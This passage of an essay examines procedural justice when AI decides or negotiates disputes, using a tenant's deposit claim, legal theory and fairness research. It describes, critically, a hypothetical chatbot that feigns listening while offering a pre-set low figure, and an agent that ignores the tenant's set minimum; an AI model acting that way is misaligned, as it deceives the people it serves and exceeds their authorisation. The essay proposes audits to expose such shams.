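One reply is that an appeal can be useful even if humans are less accurate on average. A person who reviews only contested cases needs to catch the mistakes that the machine can't recognise, such as a photograph of the wrong kitchen. An AI system may also make the same error in thousands of cases, and running it again won't necessarily reveal the problem. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a right to challenge automated decisions. This right is narrower than a right to have a human decide from the start, so Huq's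 objections to the general right count less against it.

Bargaining needs a different reply, because a settlement binds people who have agreed to it, whether or not it is accurate. Even if an AI predicted perfectly that the tenant would accept 520 pounds, she would not yet have accepted it. She can consent in advance by authorising the agent to accept on her behalf, but without that authorisation, a well-calibrated prediction is no substitute for her consent. Huq's argument is about decisions that the state imposes, so he could agree with this.

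### Could the tenant still refuse the 520 pounds?

In the deposit dispute, the answer depends mainly on what she authorised and what the landlord knew. The table applies general principles of English contract law. Its answers about AI agents are less certain than the rest because courts have had few chances to consider such agents.

| What happened | Can she refuse? |
|---|---|
| The agent reported an offer of £520 and asked her | Yes |
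| The agent agreed to £520 "subject to her approval" | Yes |
| She let the agent accept £450 or more, and it accepted £520 | Probably not |
| She set a minimum of £550, the agent ignored it, and the landlord didn't know | Probably not, though she may have a claim against the supplier |
| The same, but the landlord knew about her minimum | Probably yes |
| The landlord won the agent's agreement with false evidence about the worktop | Probably yes |
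| An adjudicator awarded £520 after both sides agreed to be bound | No, though data protection law may entitle her to human review if an AI decided alone |

Refusing the deal would rarely be wise unless the tenant wants a ruling that the worktop wasn't her fault. An honest bill would leave her 450 pounds, so an adjudicator would probably give her 70 pounds less than the agent did. The landlord also has to consent to adjudication, and if he doesn't, she may have to go to court.

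The power to refuse could still raise her opinion of the process, since the forecasting experiments suggest that even slight control could do so. They don't show whether a veto would raise her opinion from 0.5 to about 0.69, the level at which 520 pounds made up for delegating in the earlier worked example. If it did, she would be as willing to accept the deal as one she had bargained for herself, even though she had told the landlord nothing about the fan.

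## Perceived fairness and deserved legitimacy

A veto or a better conversation might make the tenant more willing to accept her 520 pounds, but that wouldn't show whether the deal deserves her acceptance. Perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision deserves to be followed, differs from *deserved legitimacy*, which is whether the decision or decision-maker actually deserves to be followed. Fairness ratings measure only people's beliefs, as psychologists intend. Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler explain that lawyers use "procedural justice" to mean the fairness of a process, while psychologists use it to mean people's assessment of that fairness.

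### Two settlements

Suppose again that an honest bill would leave the tenant 450 pounds. In one version of the dispute, she authorises her agent to accept at least 450 pounds. The agent examines the photographs, raises the broken extractor fan, answers the landlord's objections truthfully and settles at 450. She then learns that no person on the landlord's side read her account, calls the deal a sham and tries to back out.

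In another version, a letting company's chatbot handles her claim. It spends 15 minutes asking about her kitchen, thanks her for her clear explanations and assures her it has considered everything. It then offers 250 pounds, a figure the company's software set before the chat began. She feels she had a fair hearing and takes the money.

The 450-pound deal has the better claim to be followed, even though the chatbot would score higher in a satisfaction survey. She authorised the deal, nobody deceived anyone, and the amount is right. She may reasonably regret that the landlord never acknowledged her side, but that is hardly a reason to undo it. She also agreed to the 250 pounds, but partly because she was mistaken about how the company had reached its offer.

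People can also believe that a system's results are just while thinking little of its procedures. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012) argues that in the uncommon case where a criminal justice system can effectively pursue a reputation for only one of these, it should choose just results. That would count against the chatbot, but a reputation for just results can be undeserved too. The letting company could gain one by publicising its few generous settlements.

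### How good treatment could pacify people

MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, warned that people's wish for a say and for respect leaves them open to manipulation. Earlier critics had called the problem *false consciousness*, a Marxist term for false beliefs that go against people's own interests and help to keep them at a disadvantage. The charge against procedural justice can be set out in four claims:

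1. People judge a process largely by how it treats them, for example by whether someone listens politely.
2. An authority can treat people well without making its decisions any fairer.
3. People who feel well treated are less likely to contest a bad decision.
4. Authorities gain when people don't contest their decisions.

Authorities therefore have both the means and a motive to offer good treatment instead of good decisions.

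There is plenty of evidence that people care how they are treated. In a study of personal injury and similar cases in three American counties, litigants' satisfaction with the outcome was more strongly related to how dignified they found the process than to how long the case took or what it cost them.

An anecdote in MacCoun's review shows how easily an authority can separate treatment from results. A colleague of MacCoun's watched lawyers agree on a settlement, but one feared his client would insist on a proper hearing. The judge put on a robe, took the client into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness stand. She then accepted the deal the lawyers had already made. A judge has time for few such sessions, but a chatbot could give one to every claimant at almost no cost.

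Substantial correlational evidence suggests that treating people well makes them less likely to challenge an outcome. In federal courts in nine American states, litigants could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. How fair they thought the procedure was predicted their choice better than the size of the award did (0.47 compared with 0.20, on a standardised scale). In a survey of 996 people who had been sacked or laid off, whether they filed a claim was more closely related to how they were treated during the dismissal than to how much money they expected to win.

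The same survey gives an idea of what authorities could gain. Employers could have saved an estimated 13,200 dollars per dismissal by making sure that employees felt honestly and respectfully treated. Some of that saving would come from avoiding weak claims prompted by hurt feelings, and the rest from people with good claims not pursuing them.

However, the charge, like the case for fair procedures, depends on people being more willing to accept a decision when the process seems fair. In one of the Swedish classroom experiments, letting students discuss a proposal made the process seem clearly fairer but hardly changed their acceptance of the decision. If genuine discussion sometimes fails to win acceptance, sham discussion will sometimes fail too.

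The four claims also don't establish that authorities do this on purpose. MacCoun recalls an insurance executive who asked him and another researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims. That is only one executive, and MacCoun suggests researchers study how authorities choose their procedures as well as how citizens react to them.

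Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, aims part of the charge at researchers. He argues that the finding that people care more about procedures than outcomes can become the view that they *ought* to, partly because just outcomes are hard to define. The warning is fair, though MacCoun points out that researchers in the field have often acknowledged the risk of false consciousness.

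### Do people see through it?

One reply to the charge is that people notice when a procedure is a sham. In the frustration effect, for example, people become angrier when they are consulted and then overruled. People also resist when they know the result is wrong. MacCoun describes research by Linda Skitka and a colleague in which participants who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought his conviction was unfair, however fair the trial had been.

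But the tenant doesn't know what her deposit claim is worth or how the chatbot reached its figure. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents may not have noticed that their deals were worse. Fox, drawing on work by Ronald Cohen, writes that employees can see through token consultation by their managers, but that people generally don't react this way in legal settings, where institutions present the decision-maker as neutral. A company can present software as neutral at least as easily.

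Two experiments in *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005) support both sides. In one, participants reacted worst when the experimenter gave somebody else a say but not them, and both the experimenter and the other person belonged to a different group. They evidently noticed signs of bias. In the other, the experimenter openly favoured another participant, which made reactions worse only among people who had no chance to give their opinion. Having a say apparently made people more tolerant of a bias they had been shown, which is what the critics fear.

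The 1990 experiment on work goals is also worrying, because students who gave their opinion after the decision felt more in control than those who gave none, even though the experimenter had told them that the decision was final. Lind, Kanfer and Earley warned that people would be even more likely to overestimate their control if a decision-maker hid the fact that their opinions had no effect.

Another reply is that talk of false consciousness is patronising. According to *Common Knowledge and Ideological Critique*, social scientists have largely abandoned the idea because it seemed to belittle ordinary people's experience and favour the views of experts. MacCoun answers that researchers can compare what people believe about a procedure with what happens in it, without having to decide what is just. If the tenant thinks her account influenced the offer and the company's records show that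 the figure came first, she is wrong about a fact, and telling her so isn't condescending.

Defenders of procedural justice can also say that good treatment is valuable whatever it produces. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of three prisoners denied oral hearings. According to Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law*, the court accepted that fair procedures tend to improve decisions, but also held that they respect people's dignity and that people who have no say are likely to feel a "sense of injustice". The Parole Board then told staff, in its *Annex E Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013), that a prisoner might be owed a hearing even if it would have no material effect on the outcome.

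This is a good reason to treat people well, but it doesn't answer the charge. The tenant may have valued the chatbot's courtesy, and would still have valued it alongside an offer of 450 pounds.

### What a hearing is for

Whether an AI's decision deserves to be followed depends partly on why people should have a hearing. On an *instrumental* view, procedures matter only for the outcomes they produce. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) discusses two versions of this view in analyzing AI that assists judges.

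The legal economist Richard Posner argued that a legal system should minimise the combined cost of its mistakes and its procedures. Suppose a human hearing costs 60 pounds and its mistakes cost society an average of 10 pounds per case, while an AI hearing costs 2 pounds and its mistakes cost 30. By this standard the AI hearing is the better choice, because its total is 32 pounds rather than 70, even though its mistakes cost more.

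The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a person is entitled to win if the law is on her side, even if society as a whole loses. A wrong ruling therefore does the tenant a moral harm that savings elsewhere can't cancel. But he didn't think people have a right to the most accurate procedure possible, so he could accept a cheap AI hearing for small claims if the public had chosen it democratically and everyone shared the risk of error equally.

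On both versions, speaking to an AI is worthwhile only if it improves the decision. Double Aspect's *Due Process among Humans* (2025) criticises the similar view that only innocent people deserve due process in criminal trials, and that everyone receives it because nobody can tell in advance who is innocent. If that were right, a machine that could reliably identify the guilty would make trials pointless. Anyone who would still want a trial must think hearings do more than find the right answer.

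#### Fuller and the chance to argue

Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, defined adjudication by how the affected person takes part, through a guaranteed chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. An impartial official isn't enough, since the judge at a livestock show is impartial too but doesn't have to let a farmer argue for his cow. Fuller thought "the whole proceeding becomes a farce" unless the decision is at least an attempt at a rational answer, because argument is the only way the parties to a case can take part.

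By this standard, an AI that accepts the tenant's statement and then awards her the average for her postcode isn't adjudicating, even if the average is about right. But the definition doesn't obviously require a human. Fuller remarks that we condemn a judge who sleeps through the arguments, and an AI that works through every argument would do better than that judge.

Fuller also thought that some problems don't suit adjudication because every part of the answer affects every other part. He gives the example of a collection of paintings left to two museums in equal shares. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and another picture more, so there is no single question for the two sides to argue about. Dividing Anna and Ben's sofa, television and bicycle is a small version of the same problem. An AI could calculate a division, but a formal hearing about each item would give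 Anna and Ben little real influence over the result.

Fuller points out that each side in a contract negotiation is generally free to ignore the other's arguments, and that a trade needs no justification beyond suiting both parties. So a negotiation can still be genuine if a landlord only skims the messages from a tenant's agent. The tenant would have a much stronger complaint if her own agent misreported the landlord's offers or only pretended to use what she had told it. The deserved legitimacy of a settlement seems to depend mainly on whether both sides knew what they were agreeing to.

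#### Waldron and having a view of one's own

In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, Jeremy Waldron argues that a hearing treats people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. He contrasts this with deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, which has no view. An AI that predicted from the tenant's age and payment record that she had scorched the worktop, without hearing from her, would treat her much as one treats the house, even if such predictions were right 95% of the time.

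Waldron lists procedural rights that people should have before a government imposes a penalty or serious loss on them. These rights include being present, confronting witnesses, arguing about what the law means, appealing, and receiving reasons that respond to the evidence and arguments. The list fits a state court better than a private deposit scheme. A well-designed AI could help provide most of these rights, but the list also includes a legally trained and independent judicial officer, which Waldron presumably took to mean a person.

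Waldron acknowledges that people can't be sure how a rule will apply if the parties may dispute its meaning. Consistency is one of the main attractions of an AI judge, but if its designers achieved this by making it ignore unusual arguments, they would give up part of what he thinks a hearing is for.

### Must the listener understand?

"Understanding" can mean at least two things here. In the practical sense, a listener understands the tenant's point about the fan if it can recognise that the fan helps to explain a greasy oven but not a scorched worktop, and can adjust the decision to match. On all of these views, an AI without this ability can't give her a hearing. On an instrumental view, the AI needs no other kind of understanding, and Fuller's definition doesn't clearly require one either.

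The other meaning of respect involves a mind that can appreciate what it is like to be called dirty by one's landlord. Waldron's argument can be read as requiring this. He writes that applying a rule to someone involves attention to a point of view and respect for a personality. Perhaps only a conscious being can give either. But he also describes law as a way of governing people that treats them with respect. Institutions can show respect through rules that their staff write and answer for, such as a rule that makes a bored judge hear both sides. On that reading, software could conduct a respectful hearing without feeling respect for anyone.

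The tenant might reply that even a bored judge could come to sympathise with her, whereas a program can't. If being heard includes the possibility that another person will come to see things her way, an AI hearing lacks something, however accurate it is. A designer can at least avoid implying that the program sympathises, by replacing "I understand how upsetting this was" with "I have noted that the fan was broken and will check this against the inventory", which describes only what software can do.

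### When ratings become the target

A company can run a sham without intending to. Suppose it tests two versions of an AI adjudicator on real disputes. One studies the photographs carefully and sends a curt letter. It decides 90% of cases correctly, and users rate its fairness at 4.4 out of 7. The other skims the photographs and chats warmly, and users rate its fairness at 5.0, although it decides only 80% of cases correctly. If the company keeps the version with the higher rating, its users will be happier even though it will make 1,000 more wrong decisions in every 10,000 disputes.

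The timing of the survey could make this worse. MacCoun describes research by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people chose a procedure mostly to get the best outcome, but afterwards judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. So the same users might choose the careful version beforehand and rate the friendly one higher afterwards. MacCoun doesn't think it is obvious which opinion to trust, since the later one could reflect experience or an effort to feel better about the result. The company could survey users at both times and look into any large difference.

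Explanations can mislead people in a similar way. A computer scientist can often give a plausible reason for an AI's output that isn't the real one. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that this may not matter if explanations are only meant to let people join a reasoned debate, because human judges don't reveal all their real motives either. But they warn that such explanations can become *procedural sedatives*, which make a process seem fairer while the injustice continues.

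Metikoš and van Domselaar argue for *effective contestation*, meaning that litigants should have a realistic chance of finding and challenging an AI's mistakes. Explanations would then have to concern the person's own case, make sense to someone with little time, money or technical knowledge, and be faithful to how the system reached its result. This may require simpler models, which are sometimes less accurate. Metikoš and van Domselaar accept the possible loss of accuracy, partly because they hope that litigants' corrections will improve decisions. That hope seems realistic when the AI has used a photograph of the wrong kitchen, but less so when the error lies in a statistical pattern that no tenant could detect from her own case.

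### Telling real voice from theatre

A hearing can be genuine even if the tenant loses, and *Osborn* suggests that it can be worth holding even if it probably won't change the result. It becomes a sham when the people who run it falsely lead her to believe that her words count.

| Question | How to check | Sign of theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Can what people say change the result? | Rerun old cases without a relevant statement | The results stay the same |
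| Does the system decide after hearing them? | Record when it fixes the figure | The figure comes first |
| Are its reasons the real ones? | Remove the fact it cites and rerun the case | The same result appears with a new reason |
| Can ordinary users correct it? | Plant errors in practice cases | Few users can get them fixed |
| Do ratings reflect good decisions? | Compare ratings of right and wrong decisions | Both get equally high ratings |
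| Would people still approve if they knew? | Explain how the system used their words and ask again | Ratings collapse |

To test whether statements change results, the designer should pick cases in which experienced adjudicators agree that the tenant's statement should change the award, because in many cases the photographs settle the matter. Suppose the designer finds 200 cases where it should. If removing the statement changes the award in 150 of them, and making its tone ruder changes only 10, the system is responding mainly to what people say. If each change alters 10 awards, the statement matters no more than its tone.

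The check on reasons can also mislead when applied to a single decision, because the decision may have two good reasons, each sufficient on its own. It is much more suspicious if a system nearly always finds a new reason for the same result.

With an AI representative, the designer would check whether the tenant's instructions change what the agent tells the landlord and which offers it accepts. Human reviewers need checking too, since even a brief human review can make an AI's decision seem as fair as a person's. A deposit scheme could slip some drafts with known mistakes into a reviewer's pile and count how many the reviewer corrects.

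The two settlements differ on the last question in the table. The tenant who took 250 pounds would probably be furious to learn that the company had fixed its figure before she spoke. The tenant who tried to back out of her 450-pound deal might change her mind if she read the transcript and saw that the landlord's side had reduced the bill because her agent brought up the fan.
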